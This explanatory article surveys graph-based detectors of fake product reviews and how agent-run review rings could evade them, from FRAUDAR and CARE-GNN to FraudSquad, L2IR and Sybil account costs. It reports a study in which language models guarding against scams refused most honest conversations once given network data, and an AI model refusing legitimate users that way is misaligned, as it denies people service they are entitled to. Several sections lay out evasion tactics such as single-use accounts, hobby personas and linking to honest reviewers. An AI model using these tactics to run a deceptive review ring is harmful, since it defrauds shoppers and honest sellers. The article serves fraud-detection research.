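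The shortcut can therefore miss the best set, but Hooi and colleagues prove that it always finds one with at least half the highest possible score, g*. Every node in the best set must contribute at least g* to the set's total, since removing a node that contributed less would raise the score. When the algorithm is about to remove the first member of the best set, the whole set is still there, so this node contributes at least g*. The algorithm always removes the smallest contributor, so every other remaining node contributes at least g* too. Each link counts towards two nodes, so the total suspiciousness is at least half the number of remaining nodes times g*. Dividing by the number of nodes gives a score of at least g*/2.

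This guarantee applies to a group's density and doesn't establish that its accounts are fraudulent. If a ring scores 7 and an honest community scores 4, an algorithm could return the honest community and still meet the guarantee.

### Camouflage and fresh accounts

Without weights, the patch formed by the broker's 50 accounts and 20 clients has 500 reviews and 70 nodes, so it scores 500/70, or about 7.1. Suppose that agents make each account look normal by reviewing 50 popular products from sellers who have not paid for reviews. This adds 2,500 links, but they all lead to products outside the patch, so its score stays the same.

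FRAUDAR's weights preserve this result because they depend only on how many reviews each client's product has, and camouflage reviews of other products don't change that number. Hooi and colleagues point out that weights based on how many reviews an account posts would not preserve it, because a ring could then reduce the weight of its fake reviews by posting many others.

The FRAUDAR paper tested its method by planting 200 fraudulent accounts and 200 fraudulent products in a sample of Amazon reviews. Once each planted account had posted about eight fake reviews, FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 95%, with or without camouflage, and even when the accounts were hijacked from real users. On a 2009 copy of Twitter's network, it found a group of 4,031 accounts that had made 68% of the possible follows to a second group of 4,313. People who labelled a sample without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had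 flagged judged 57% of these followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, leaving 43% unconfirmed. They judged 12% of random accounts outside the two groups to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended.

Camouflage can also harm innocent sellers. If all 50 accounts review the same bestselling kettle, adding the kettle to the patch raises the score to 550/71, or about 7.7, so the detector would flag the kettle too. He and colleagues worry that sellers could deliberately cause this by buying fake reviews for their competitors to get them banned. They suggest that platforms rank suspected products lower in search results instead of banning them.

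Camouflage does not change the score, but fresh accounts lower it quickly. The table shows the same 500 reviews on the same 20 products, without weights.

| Accounts in the ring | Reviews per account | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.96 |

If every account posts only once, each review adds another node, so the score stays below 1 however many reviews the ring posts. The whole Amazon sample that Hooi and colleagues used has about 28,000 reviews and 28,000 nodes, for a score of about 1. A ring of single-use accounts is therefore no denser than its surroundings, and a density detector will not find it.

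Hooi and colleagues observe that the densest honest blocks in a graph largely determine how hard fraud is to detect. If an honest community scores 4, a ring of a little over 105 accounts scores lower, so a broker can hide the ring behind that community. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) also attributes dense patches to the reuse of accounts and phone numbers, and considers FRAUDAR vulnerable to fraudsters whose actions are less synchronized.

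A ring that can't get more accounts can post very few fake reviews if it wants to be sure of avoiding detection. Hooi and colleagues calculate that, in a sample of Tripadvisor reviews, 50 accounts serving between 100 and 1,000 businesses would have to fill less than 2% of the possible links between accounts and businesses. That is fewer than one fake review per business, which no client would pay for. However, the sample was very sparse, with about 90,000 reviews by 82,000 users, and the ring could post more in a denser graph.

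### Finding the products that buy reviews

The best test of these ideas on fraud that researchers observed directly is He and colleagues' classifier, which tries to tell the products in the Facebook recruitment groups from their competitors. They linked any two products that shared reviewers and calculated four features of each product's place in the network:

- Degree is the number of reviewers it shares with other products, added up over all of them.
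- Eigenvector centrality is high if it shares many reviewers with products that themselves share many.
- PageRank is similar, but a neighbour with many neighbours of its own counts for less.
- The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that also have reviewers in common.

In the small example, the lamp has a degree of 5 because it shares three reviewers with the kettle and two with the scale. Its clustering coefficient is 1 because the kettle and the scale also share reviewers. An honest bestseller may share a few reviewers with each of hundreds of products, but those products will mostly have no reviewers in common.

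He et al. trained the classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. They compared the network features with review text, images, and metadata such as ratings, the time between reviews, and the share of reviews with photographs.

| Evidence used | Ranks a random buyer above a random competitor | Buyers caught | Competitors correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 89.0% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
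| Metadata | 87.4% | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Text | 85.7% | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 59.2% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| Everything | 93.2% | 83.2% | 88.1% |

The network was the best single source of data for catching buyers. Just two of its features, the clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality, were enough to rank a buyer above a competitor 87.9% of the time. But of the roughly 840 products in the test set, the network model classified only about eight more correctly than the metadata model did.

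The network model also wrongly flagged more products than the text or metadata models did, although the paper describes it as better on every measure. If one product in ten has bought reviews, a product flagged by the text model has a 47% chance of being one of them, compared with 35% for the network model. The trade-off is that the text model misses nearly half of the products with bought reviews.

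These figures come from reviews that people wrote and sellers bought in 2019 and 2020. The text and metadata scores should get worse before the network score when agents run the ring.

Sherry He and colleagues then looked for sellers who buy fake reviews, without using labels, in a public dataset of about 65,000 products and 11 million reviews covering Amazon's whole Home & Kitchen category. They sorted the products into 20 clusters by network features and metadata. Two clusters, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the products whose sellers had likely bought reviews. In one of the two, 83% of the products were of this kind. Hollenbeck told UCLA Anderson Review that if Amazon ran a similar analysis and found such a cluster, it would be reasonable to suspect that some of the cluster's sellers had bought reviews.

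But nobody had observed these products' sellers buying reviews. The researchers identified the likely buyers with their own classifier, which relies on many of the same features as the clustering, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. The classifier also flagged surprisingly few products, roughly 1,300 in total. It had wrongly flagged 12% of competitors in the earlier test, and at that rate it should have flagged more than 7,000 honest products in this category. Perhaps many of the supposedly honest competitors in the earlier test were also buying reviews, or perhaps the classifier misses many buyers on new data.

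### What makes the structure hard to fake

He and colleagues argue that network traces are hard to hide because the pool of shoppers is limited. This argument holds only if accounts are scarce, brokers reuse them, and the reused accounts connect different clients.

Any one broker has fewer accounts to draw on than the trade as a whole. FOX6 News' *Massive database of fake Amazon reviews exposed* reports on a leaked server of messages between sellers and reviewers that potentially involved more than 200,000 people. If half of them were reviewers, they could give 2,500 products 40 reviews each before anyone had to review a second product. But no broker directs all the reviewers, and they choose products they want.

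How scarce software-controlled accounts are depends on the platform. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* mentions a campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that used three million fake accounts to follow 20 customers, so accounts there were not scarce. A marketplace can make accounts scarce by requiring a purchase or a verified phone before it accepts a review. Whether a ring can afford to abandon its old accounts then depends on the price of new ones.

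The best direct evidence of reuse comes from Google's app store. Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues (2018), in *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems*, contacted 100 freelancers who bid for fake-review jobs. The 23 most responsive each revealed between 22 and 86 accounts they controlled. The researchers added other accounts with closely matching review histories, for a total of 2,664 accounts that had posted 111,714 reviews of 2,175 apps. That is about 42 reviews per account and an unweighted density score of about 23. The true figure for typical fraudsters may be lower, because about half the accounts were included for having reviewed the same apps as the others.

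These fraudsters had little reason to give up an account. More than a year later, 2,068 of the 2,664 accounts were still active, 529 were empty, and 67 no longer existed. Google had deleted few of them, if any. Of 14 fraudsters who answered a separate survey, four said they never abandon an account and five said they use each one until they can no longer log in. If a platform closed accounts after their first few fake reviews, fraudsters would get fewer reviews from each account and the patches would become less dense. The ring would have to buy more accounts to post the same number of reviews, so the platform would benefit even though its detector found less.

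Refunded shoppers have a different reason to keep reviewing: they want more free products, and agents don't change that. This motive also fits the results of Overgoor and colleagues, who used only public traces to identify most of the recruited reviewers they had observed.

Reused accounts connect clients only if the clients share a supplier. Rahman and colleagues found clusters of accounts that reviewed almost nothing except one developer's apps, and suspected that the developer or its employees had created them. A seller with one product and 25 private accounts has a score of 25/26 and no patch. A seller with several products does create a patch, but the loyal customers of an honest brand create one too. Agents may make private accounts more common. If a seller can run a small ring with software instead of hiring a broker, it has no reason to use its accounts to review anyone else's products,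 although each seller then has to obtain its own accounts.

Groups are also harder to tell apart when a seller hires several suppliers. Many of the app developers hired more than one freelancer for a job, and any two freelancers worked together on at most four jobs, so the reviewers of one app could include several separate groups. Rahman and colleagues separated these groups by repeatedly cutting the network of an app's reviewers at its weakest point, as long as both pieces were denser than the whole. They then matched each group to a freelancer by writing style and were right 95% of the time. The cutting should still work on a ring run by agents, but matching by style probably won't if the ring tells a language model to vary its prose.

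### Fans and hobbyists

Honest reviewers form dense patches too. If 50 readers each review all ten volumes of a fantasy series, the readers and books form a patch of 60 nodes with 500 links. It scores 8.3, higher than the broker's ring. Weighting by popularity helps if the series is a bestseller, but not if it has a small, loyal following.

Rahman and colleagues found at least one dense group of reviewers in about 30% of 219 honest apps from reputable developers, compared with only 8% of 13,087 randomly chosen apps. The largest groups among the honest apps were people who reviewed popular apps, such as Google's and Facebook's, or shared an interest in games or social apps. Group size distinguished fraudulent apps from honest ones better than the presence of a group did. The densest group had more than ten accounts in 80% of the apps known to have bought reviews, but in only 7% of the honest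 ones.

Shared interests can make a density detector almost useless. In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an academic conference in which 140 language model agents bid for papers to review. Eighteen of them colluded in rings of two or three, bidding for one another's papers only when the papers matched their expertise. The density detector FRAUDAR flagged 97 reviewers, including 15 of the colluders. Its precision was about 15%, barely above the 13% expected from picking reviewers at random. Another detector, given only the strongest bids, flagged about four reviewers on average. About three of them were colluders, so it missed about 15 of the 18.

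Collusion is much harder to detect at a conference than in a marketplace. Each reviewer considered 20 of only 100 papers, so everyone overlapped with everyone else, and the rings were tiny. But the colluders' approach would suit a review ring. An agent could give each account a hobby and accept only clients whose products fit it, so that a ring of supposed camping enthusiasts reviewed only tents, stoves and lanterns. The broker would need enough paying clients in each hobby to keep the accounts busy, and would have to turn away other business or maintain more accounts.

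A group of accounts that review the same products is more suspicious when the products have nothing else in common. Readers of a fantasy series share an interest in its author, but there is no obvious reason for the same 50 people to buy a kettle, a dog lead and a phone case from three unknown sellers. FRAUDAR can take this into account by giving particular accounts, products or reviews more weight, but somebody has to choose the weights. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) criticises older group detectors because they rely on hand-picked thresholds and a single snapshot of the network, and so stop working as fraudsters adapt. Graph models are instead trained on examples to tell fake reviewer groups from customers with shared interests.

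### What each side can see

An outside researcher usually has only part of the graph, and missing products can make a patch disappear. Suppose the broker's 50 accounts each reviewed ten of the 20 clients at random. A researcher with data on half the clients sees 250 reviews and about 60 nodes, for a score of 4.2. With data on only two clients, the researcher sees 50 reviews by about 38 accounts, and the score falls to about 1.2, close to that of unrelated accounts.

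Partial data can also make detection look easier than it is. He and colleagues took their buyers from a limited set of Facebook groups, so the buyers' products were likely to share reviewers. A seller who recruited reviewers elsewhere would have had fewer links to the rest of the sample and might have looked honest. The researchers also saw only the reviews that Amazon published. Amazon has the whole graph, including reviews it blocked, and can compare it with internet addresses. Mukherjee and colleagues expected that using such addresses would improve their own method.

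Hooi and colleagues assume that fraudsters know the entire graph and how the detector works, which is a sensible worst case for a proof. A real broker can have agents collect public reviews and estimate how dense honest communities are, but can't see the reviews a platform has blocked or the score at which it acts.

Brokers who recruit shoppers also don't always know what else those shoppers review. A broker may use each shopper once and assume that no patch exists, while the same shoppers are collecting free products from four other brokers. The platform sees all five sets of reviews, and the links among them form a patch that none of the brokers planned. An operator whose agents control every account, however, knows exactly how often each one has posted and can retire it before a patch forms, if the operator can afford a replacement.

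## Models trained on the whole network of reviewers and products

FRAUDAR looks for dense groups. Other detectors estimate how suspicious each account, product or review is, then spread that suspicion along the links between them, so an account with a clean record becomes suspect if most of its neighbours are. Newer versions learn from examples how much each neighbour should count. These detectors could help against language model agents, which can make each account look genuine but still have to connect it to the client's product.

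### How suspicion spreads

Akoglu, Chandy and Faloutsos introduced an early detector of this kind, FraudEagle, in *Opinion Fraud Detection in Online Reviews by Network Effects* (2013). It treats each reviewer as honest or fraudulent, each product as good or bad, and each review as positive or negative. Its main assumption, according to *FairJudge* (2017), is that fraudsters give bad products high ratings and good products low ones, while honest reviewers do the reverse.

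FraudEagle combines the evidence by belief propagation, in which neighbours in the network repeatedly update one another. The message from node i to node j is

mᵢⱼ(y) = Σₓ φᵢ(x) ψᵢⱼ(x, y) Πₖ mₖᵢ(x).

Here x is a possible label for i, such as "fraudulent", and y is a possible label for j, such as "good". φᵢ(x) is the starting belief that i has label x, and ψᵢⱼ(x, y) measures how well the two labels fit the review that connects i and j. The final product multiplies the messages i has received from its neighbours other than j.

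Suppose that 90% of reviewers are honest, that honest reviewers judge a product correctly 90% of the time, and that fraudsters give the correct verdict only 20% of the time. A kettle is equally likely to be good or bad, and it has two negative reviews and a positive one from Ann. A random reviewer has an 83% chance of giving a bad kettle a negative review and a 17% chance of giving a good one a negative review, so the two negative reviews make the kettle about 96% likely to be bad. That raises the probability that Ann is a fraudster from 10% to 39%. If she also reviews a lamp positively, her review multiplies the odds that the lamp is good by only 1.7, instead of 4.9.

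The method repeats these updates until the beliefs stop changing. It needs no labelled examples, which *EGGS* (2020) describes as especially useful for review fraud because true labels are hard to obtain.

However, FraudEagle's assumption tends to favour the majority. If three fake reviews praise a bad kettle and two honest ones criticise it, FraudEagle's first exchange of messages raises each honest critic's estimated chance of being a fraudster to 39% and leaves each fake reviewer's at 10%. A ring can easily outnumber honest customers on a new product. Many of the ring's five-star reviews will also agree with everyone else's, since the products in the Facebook recruitment groups already averaged 4.4 stars.

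SpEagle, which Rayana and Akoglu introduced in 2015, also uses the text and metadata of reviews. It makes each review a node and sets the starting beliefs from this evidence. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) reports that SpEagle ranked a random fraudulent item above an honest one about 78% of the time, on average, across three Yelp datasets, but *Social Fraud Detection Review* (2021) gives 69% for a Yelp dataset.

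According to *ColluEagle* (2019), SpEagle assumes that all of a spammer's reviews are fake. This doesn't hold for refunded shoppers, who also review things they bought for themselves. *ColluEagle* adds that both methods miss collusion, and it links pairs of accounts that have reviewed the same products. *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022) learns the starting beliefs and link settings from data instead of setting them by hand.

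All these methods start from accounts that look suspicious and spread that suspicion to linked accounts. In a ring of people, one careless member who posts 20 reviews in an afternoon can expose the rest. If agents avoid such mistakes on every account, each one looks honest at first and the methods have little suspicion to spread. A platform can create a starting point by ordering fake reviews itself and labeling the accounts that post them.

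### One round of a graph neural network

A graph neural network also updates each node from its neighbours, but it learns the rule for doing so from labelled examples. In a simplified version, each account v has a suspicion score sᵥ between 0 and 1, and one round replaces it with

sᵥ′ = ½ sᵥ + ½ × (average score of v's neighbours).

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat belong to a ring and are all linked to one another, while Dan and Eve are honest and linked to each other. Ann has disguised her account well, so her own features give her a score of only 0.3. The last column of the table shows what happens if Ann also links herself to Dan and Eve by reviewing the products they review.

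| Account | Score from own features | After one round | After one round, with Ann's extra links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bob | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Dan | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Eve | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If the platform acts on scores above 0.5, it flags Ann in the first version of the network but not in the second. She is still linked to Bob and Cat, but averaging in her honest neighbours lowers her score. FRAUDAR avoids this problem because it adds up suspicious links instead of averaging over neighbours. A real graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers instead of one score, learns the weights, and may run several rounds so that information reaches more distant nodes.

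Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, tried to prevent dilution by choosing which neighbours to average. Their detector, CARE-GNN, works as follows:

1. A small classifier predicts from each node's own features whether it is fraudulent.
2. For each kind of link, the detector ranks a node's neighbours by how close their predictions are to the node's own, and keeps only a top share of them.
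3. The share starts at one half. After each pass through the training data, it rises slightly if the chosen neighbours have become more similar and falls if they haven't.
4. The detector averages the neighbours it has kept and combines the averages from the different kinds of link.

Trained on 40% of the Yelp labels, CARE-GNN rated a random fake review as more suspicious than a random honest one 75.7% of the time. The best of the earlier graph networks scored 62.1%, and several were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On Amazon data, CARE-GNN scored 89.7%, but the small classifier did about as well without using the links.

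The selection rule should work when a fraudster's own features look at least somewhat suspicious. If Ann's score were 0.6, it would be closer to Bob's and Cat's than to Dan's and Eve's. Keeping the closer half of her neighbours would raise her score to 0.75, compared with 0.55 if the network averaged all four. But her actual score of 0.3 is closer to Dan's and Eve's, so the rule discards Bob and Cat, her fellow ring members, and her score falls to 0.2. The real classifier uses dozens of features and is harder to fool than the one in this example, but agents that make an account's features look honest would be tampering with the information CARE-GNN uses to choose neighbours.

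Dou and colleagues linked Yelp reviews by the same user, reviews of the same business with the same star rating, and reviews of the same business in the same month. For fake reviews, about 90% of the links through the same user led to another fake, compared with 5% of the links through the same business. They take the low figure as a sign that fraudsters had camouflaged themselves successfully. A simpler explanation is that the same-month rule links a fake to every honest review of the business that month, whatever the fraudster does.

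### FraudSquad and its scripted accounts

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews*, tested graph detectors on fake reviews written by language models. They started with 86,758 Amazon reviews from 2022 and chose 500 products with poor ratings and few reviews. Three models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 72B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) each wrote five positive reviews for every product, using its description and its first genuine review as a reference. This produced three datasets, each with about 2,500 fakes among the same genuine reviews.

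The team's detector, FraudSquad, treats each review as a node and uses the same three kinds of link as CARE-GNN did for Yelp. BERT, an older and fairly small language model, turns each review's text into a list of numbers. To this the detector adds a marker for whether the review is known to be normal, known to be fake or unknown. The result then passes through two layers of a gated graph transformer. In simplified form, each layer computes

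hᵢ′ = g oᵢ + (1 − g) Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where oᵢ holds the information about review i itself and vⱼ holds the information from its neighbour j. The attention weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 and set how much each neighbour counts. The gate g, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the review's own information counts against its neighbours'. Because the network learns both, it can in principle ignore the honest neighbours that dilute an ordinary average.

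Liu and colleagues trained the detectors on 1% of the labels, only about 25 fakes in each dataset, and used another 9% for validation. They then flagged the 3% of reviews with the highest scores.

| Dataset | FraudSquad precision | FraudSquad recall | Best precision among the other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 92.4% | 99.0% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3 | 91.0% | 97.8% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 89.5% | 95.7% | 75.5% |

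Only 2.8% of the reviews were fake, so a detector that flags 3% of them can reach a precision of at most about 93%, and FraudSquad came close to that. The precision gain of "up to 44.22%" that the paper reports is FraudSquad's lead, in percentage points, over a simple text-only network on the Qwen2 dataset. On the other two datasets, its lead over the best competitor was 13 or 14 points.

Liu and colleagues scripted where these fakes sat in the network instead of reusing the positions of human spammers' reviews. They took over accounts that had already posted genuine reviews, favouring the most active ones, and had each account post two five-star fakes. Each fake went up at a random time within five days of the product's first genuine review. The test therefore changed both the writing and the behaviour, but no agent chose an account, waited for the right moment or reacted to a deletion.

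The script makes the fakes easier to find in some ways. The products had poor ratings and few genuine reviews, so the five fakes probably made up most of their five-star reviews. The fakes also arrived within days of each other, usually in the same calendar month. FraudSquad's rules link reviews of the same product that share a star rating or a month, so nearly all the fakes on each product were linked. An agent that checked the product page first could have spread the fakes over a year and included some four-star ratings.

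The script is demanding in other ways. The stolen accounts had real histories, and using each one for only two fake reviews would keep any cluster they formed in the network very sparse. A broker would have to buy or hijack about 1,250 active accounts to post 2,500 reviews this way.

The fakes may also have been detectable from their writing. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so people wrote nearly all of the genuine reviews, and machine authorship was an almost perfect sign of a fake. Liu and colleagues found that BERT's text embeddings gave reasonably good accuracy even without the graph. Adding the graph helped on every dataset, but most clearly on two others that contained human-written spam. The high scores on the model-written reviews are therefore weak evidence that links between reviewers and products would expose a ring on a site where honest customers also use chatbots.

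FraudSquad did much worse on one of those human datasets, Yelp hotel reviews of which Yelp's filter marked 13.3% as fake. Its precision was 33.7% and its recall 38.0%, although it still beat every other detector tested. On spam from a Chinese question-and-answer site, its precision was 99.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese campaigns followed clearer patterns and that Yelp's filter uses more complex rules.

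### New products and the intent behind links

Two detectors from 2026 address weaknesses that agents could exploit, but neither was tested against agents. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* focuses on newly launched products, where a ring can post most of the early reviews before the network has much structure. Its model, DS-DGA-GCN, scores each node by how varied its neighbours are and how much the pattern of links around it repeats at different scales. It then uses those scores and the time between events to weight each neighbour.

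The tests used existing data from Amazon and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, and included no generated reviews. The model was right 89.8% of the time on Amazon products with more than 200 reviews, but 74.5% of the time on those with fewer than 50, which the researchers treat as new. The 74.5% was the highest accuracy of the models they compared, though a standard graph network had a slightly higher F1 score (0.730 against 0.724).

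The researchers also removed Amazon reviewers with fewer than three reviews because they considered them less likely to belong to fake groups. This would exclude any ring that uses each account only once, a tactic that matters for agents. The paper also doesn't explain how fake Amazon reviewers were identified, so it's unclear what the accuracy figures measure.

*L2IR* (Guo, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help detect fraud. The model reads each account's review history alongside similar accounts known to be fraudulent or honest, and writes a profile of the account's likely intent. A first graph network then scores how suspicious each account is and finds links between accounts scored as very suspicious and accounts scored as safe. For the 4,000 links with the widest gaps in score, the language model compares the two accounts' histories and writes a report on whether the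 link looks like camouflage. A second graph network uses the profiles and reports as extra features.

L2IR's approach helped most when labels were scarce. With 10% of the Yelp accounts available for training, L2IR ranked a random fraudster above an honest user 89.2% of the time, compared with 86.3% for CARE-GNN. With 40% available, another graph network, PMP, did better than L2IR.

In the datasets Guo and colleagues chose, fraudsters were linked to other fraudsters about as often as they would be if the links were random. In the Amazon data, 7.9% of fraudsters' neighbours were fraudulent, compared with 6.9% of all users. In the Yelp data, the figures were 9.6% and 12.0%. Guo and colleagues say the datasets contain heavy camouflage because fewer than 10% of a fraudster's neighbours were fraudulent, but the datasets link users for things such as giving the same rating in the same week, which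 strangers often do. L2IR may be good at ignoring these accidental links, but that doesn't show it can recognise links a fraudster has made on purpose.

The accounts in both datasets had established histories, which no ring of agents had written to mislead a reader. If an agent gave an account a plausible hobby and a steady record of related purchases, the language model might generate an innocent explanation for the account's links. L2IR would then be relying on writing and personas that agents can produce easily.

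### What the benchmarks measure

Most of these results depend on a few public datasets, and the Yelp ones take their labels from Yelp's filter. *Can LLMs Find Fraudsters?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives graph detectors GPT-4's descriptions of fraudsters and of different kinds of link, but it also uses a Yelp dataset labelled this way. For Amazon, Dou and colleagues labelled users as fraudulent if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and as honest if more than 80% were. This rule could mislabel honest customers who write dull or unpopular reviews, as well as rings whose reviews people find useful.

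When a benchmark uses a platform's filter decisions as labels, detectors score well by imitating the filter, and even a perfect detector can score badly. Suppose 150 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and the filter hides 145 reviews, of which 90 are fake and 55 are honest. A perfect detector would flag all 150 fakes, but the benchmark would count only 90 of them as fake, so the detector's measured precision would be 60% (90 of 150) and its measured recall 62% (90 of 145). A detector that copied the filter exactly would score 100% on both measures while missing 60 fakes.

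This problem becomes worse when rings change their behaviour. Agents learn from which of their reviews disappear, and the reviews that stay online are the most likely to enter a benchmark with the label "honest". A detector trained on those labels would learn to accept such reviews.

People with access to a platform's records can provide a better check than labels from an automatic filter. *REV2* (Kumar, Hooi and colleagues, 2018) gave fraud investigators at Flipkart, an Indian marketplace, the 150 users that its method rated least trustworthy. The investigators confirmed that 127 were fraudulent, a precision of about 85%. This result doesn't show how many fraudsters were missing from the list.

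### Training against a spammer who adapts

Two of CARE-GNN's creators also worked on a detector trained against an opponent that changes tactics. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, objected to judging detectors by accuracy, because some fakes do far more harm than others. They estimated a product's revenue as

f = 0.035 × (average rating − site average) + 0.036 × (average rating from elite accounts) + 1.

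Elite accounts belong to established reviewers whose opinions a site displays more prominently. In the experiments, any account with more than ten reviews counted as elite. The damage from an attack is the rise in f caused by the fakes the detector misses.

Suppose a product has 20 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, including two from elite accounts that also average 3.5. A ring adds 25 five-star reviews, 20 from new accounts and five from elite ones, which raises f by about 0.068. A detector that catches all 20 reviews from the new accounts has 80% recall, but the five from elite accounts still raise f by 0.049, so the detector has prevented only about 28% of the increase.

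Dou and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on Yelp data. Four of the five detectors they tested prevented little of the damage even when their recall reached 80%. The fifth, FRAUDAR, worked better against some attacks than others. The table gives the damage on one of the Yelp datasets in the paper's own units.

| How the spammer picks each account | Damage against FRAUDAR | Damage against SpEagle |
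|---|---|---|
| Elite account that belief propagation finds least suspicious | 1.42 | 4.91 |
| Elite account in the least dense part of the network | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| Elite account with the least suspicious behaviour | 3.07 | 4.91 |
| Random elite account | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| New account, used once | 0.58 | 0.59 |

A ring that uses new accounts avoids creating a dense patch, but it does little damage under this formula because new accounts' reviews carry less weight. This suggests that a platform can limit the damage without finding the ring, by giving new accounts little influence over ratings. Doing so would also reduce honest newcomers' influence, and it works only while established accounts are expensive to obtain.

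The team then set up a game between a spammer, who mixes the five attacks, and a defender, who decides how much weight to give each of the five detectors. If p is the spammer's mix and q is the defender's, the aim is to find

min over q, max over p, of Σᵥ max{0, damage to product v}.

The defender looks for the detector weights that minimize the damage when the spammer responds as well as it can. In each of 50 rounds, the spammer attacks the target products and the defender removes the most suspicious 1% of reviews. The spammer then shifts towards the attacks that did the most damage, and the defender gives more weight to the detectors that would have caught the most harmful fakes.

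The resulting detector, Nash-Detect, allowed less damage than any single detector on two of the three Yelp datasets. On the third, FRAUDAR alone did better, because more of the spammer's accounts had over 100 reviews and formed large dense patches.

Agents would have more freedom than this spammer, which can change its mix of five attacks but can't invent a sixth, rewrite its reviews or slow down. The game also doesn't penalize false alarms, on the assumption that human inspectors will check each flagged review and never delete an honest one. On a large marketplace, that assumption would hide one of the main drawbacks of detection.

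In *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models that defend people against scams in conversation, which is a different problem from fake reviews. They gave some of the models a summary of the network around each case. In replayed scams, the summary raised a score for refusing early from 0.847 to as much as 0.978, where 1 is the maximum. But the share of honest conversations that the models refused also rose, from 36% to between 84% and 89%. The underlying graph network could distinguish honest cases from scams, but the language models reacted mainly to the presence of network data and much less to the level of risk it indicated. Detectors like L2IR, which also give a language model suspicion scores to interpret, need to be checked for the same fault.

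### A fair test against agents

A fair test would let agents run the ring instead of only writing text for a scripted one. They would receive a budget, an order from a client and a price for each account and purchase, and would decide which accounts to use and when to post. They would see only what a real ring sees, such as which reviews have disappeared, and only after realistic delays. The test would have to run for many rounds, with both the agents and the detector adapting, and include tactics and language models absent from the detector's training.

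To learn which signals survive, researchers would need to vary the writing and the behaviour separately. They could pair the accounts and dates of a known human ring first with human-written reviews and then with machine-written ones, and do the same for a ring whose behaviour agents had planned. If a detector catches the agents' ring only when its reviews are machine-written, the network has contributed little to detection. If it catches the ring with either kind of review, it is using the links or the timing.

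Researchers should choose the honest reviewers in the test as carefully as the fake ones. They should include recent customers who use chatbots, hobbyists who review the same products, and people who have posted only one review. Fakes should be as rare as they are on the real site. Researchers would know which fakes they had planted, but the background data would also contain unlabelled ones, so investigators would have to check a random sample of that data as well as the accounts the detector flagged.

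The results should include how much the client's rating, search position and sales improved, what the ring spent, and how many honest reviewers and sellers the detector penalised. A marketplace could run the test on a private copy of its own records without misleading any shoppers. It should repeat the test at several account prices, because a ring can afford to discard each account after one use if accounts are cheap.

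## Accounts, devices and purchases: what still costs money

A ring that uses each account only once leaves almost no pattern in the network of reviewers and products, but it needs a new account for every review. The cost of those accounts depends on what a platform requires before an account can post.

A Sybil attack is the use of many false identities by one party. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, where computers keep copies of one another's files. Ten copies are much safer than one if ten different machines hold them, but a stranger can connect one machine under ten names. The only way to tell that two names belong to different machines is to require something that one machine couldn't do alone. Douceur therefore considers tests that use up a limited resource, such as computing power, storage or bandwidth.

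An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants, because the test can't require more than that participant can manage. The tester must also test all identities at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same resources for one identity after another. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can later ask each identity for an excerpt of the data it was supposed to keep.

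If a review site charged every new reviewer $50, a ring with $5,000 could still open 100 accounts, and most honest customers would never post. If a site texts a code to each account only at sign-up, a ring can rent a phone number for a few minutes and give it back. Asking for another code at unpredictable times would force the ring to keep every number, but it would also lock out honest customers who had changed theirs.

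Douceur concluded that, under realistic assumptions, only a trusted authority that vouches for each identity can rule out a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Marketplaces mostly rely on phone companies and banks for this, since those companies have their own reasons to know who their customers are. Douceur warned that such reliance can fail when the other organisation changes its practices for unrelated reasons. For example, if a phone company starts selling SIM cards without asking for identification, fake reviews become cheaper to produce.

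### What a reviewing account needs

Many sites begin sign-up by asking for a phone number, to which they send a verification code. The site can tell the number's country and often whether it belongs to an ordinary mobile carrier or to a company that sells virtual numbers in bulk. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to numbers that can receive the code. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of these vendors' prices for more than 500 platforms.

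The researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten, using four at a time for the index. A script collects the price and stock for each combination of platform and country. The published averages give more weight to offers with more stock, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*. These are the averages for the year to July 2025.

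| Country | Price of one phone verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Across all countries, a verification for Amazon cost 12 cents on average, compared with $1.02 for WhatsApp.

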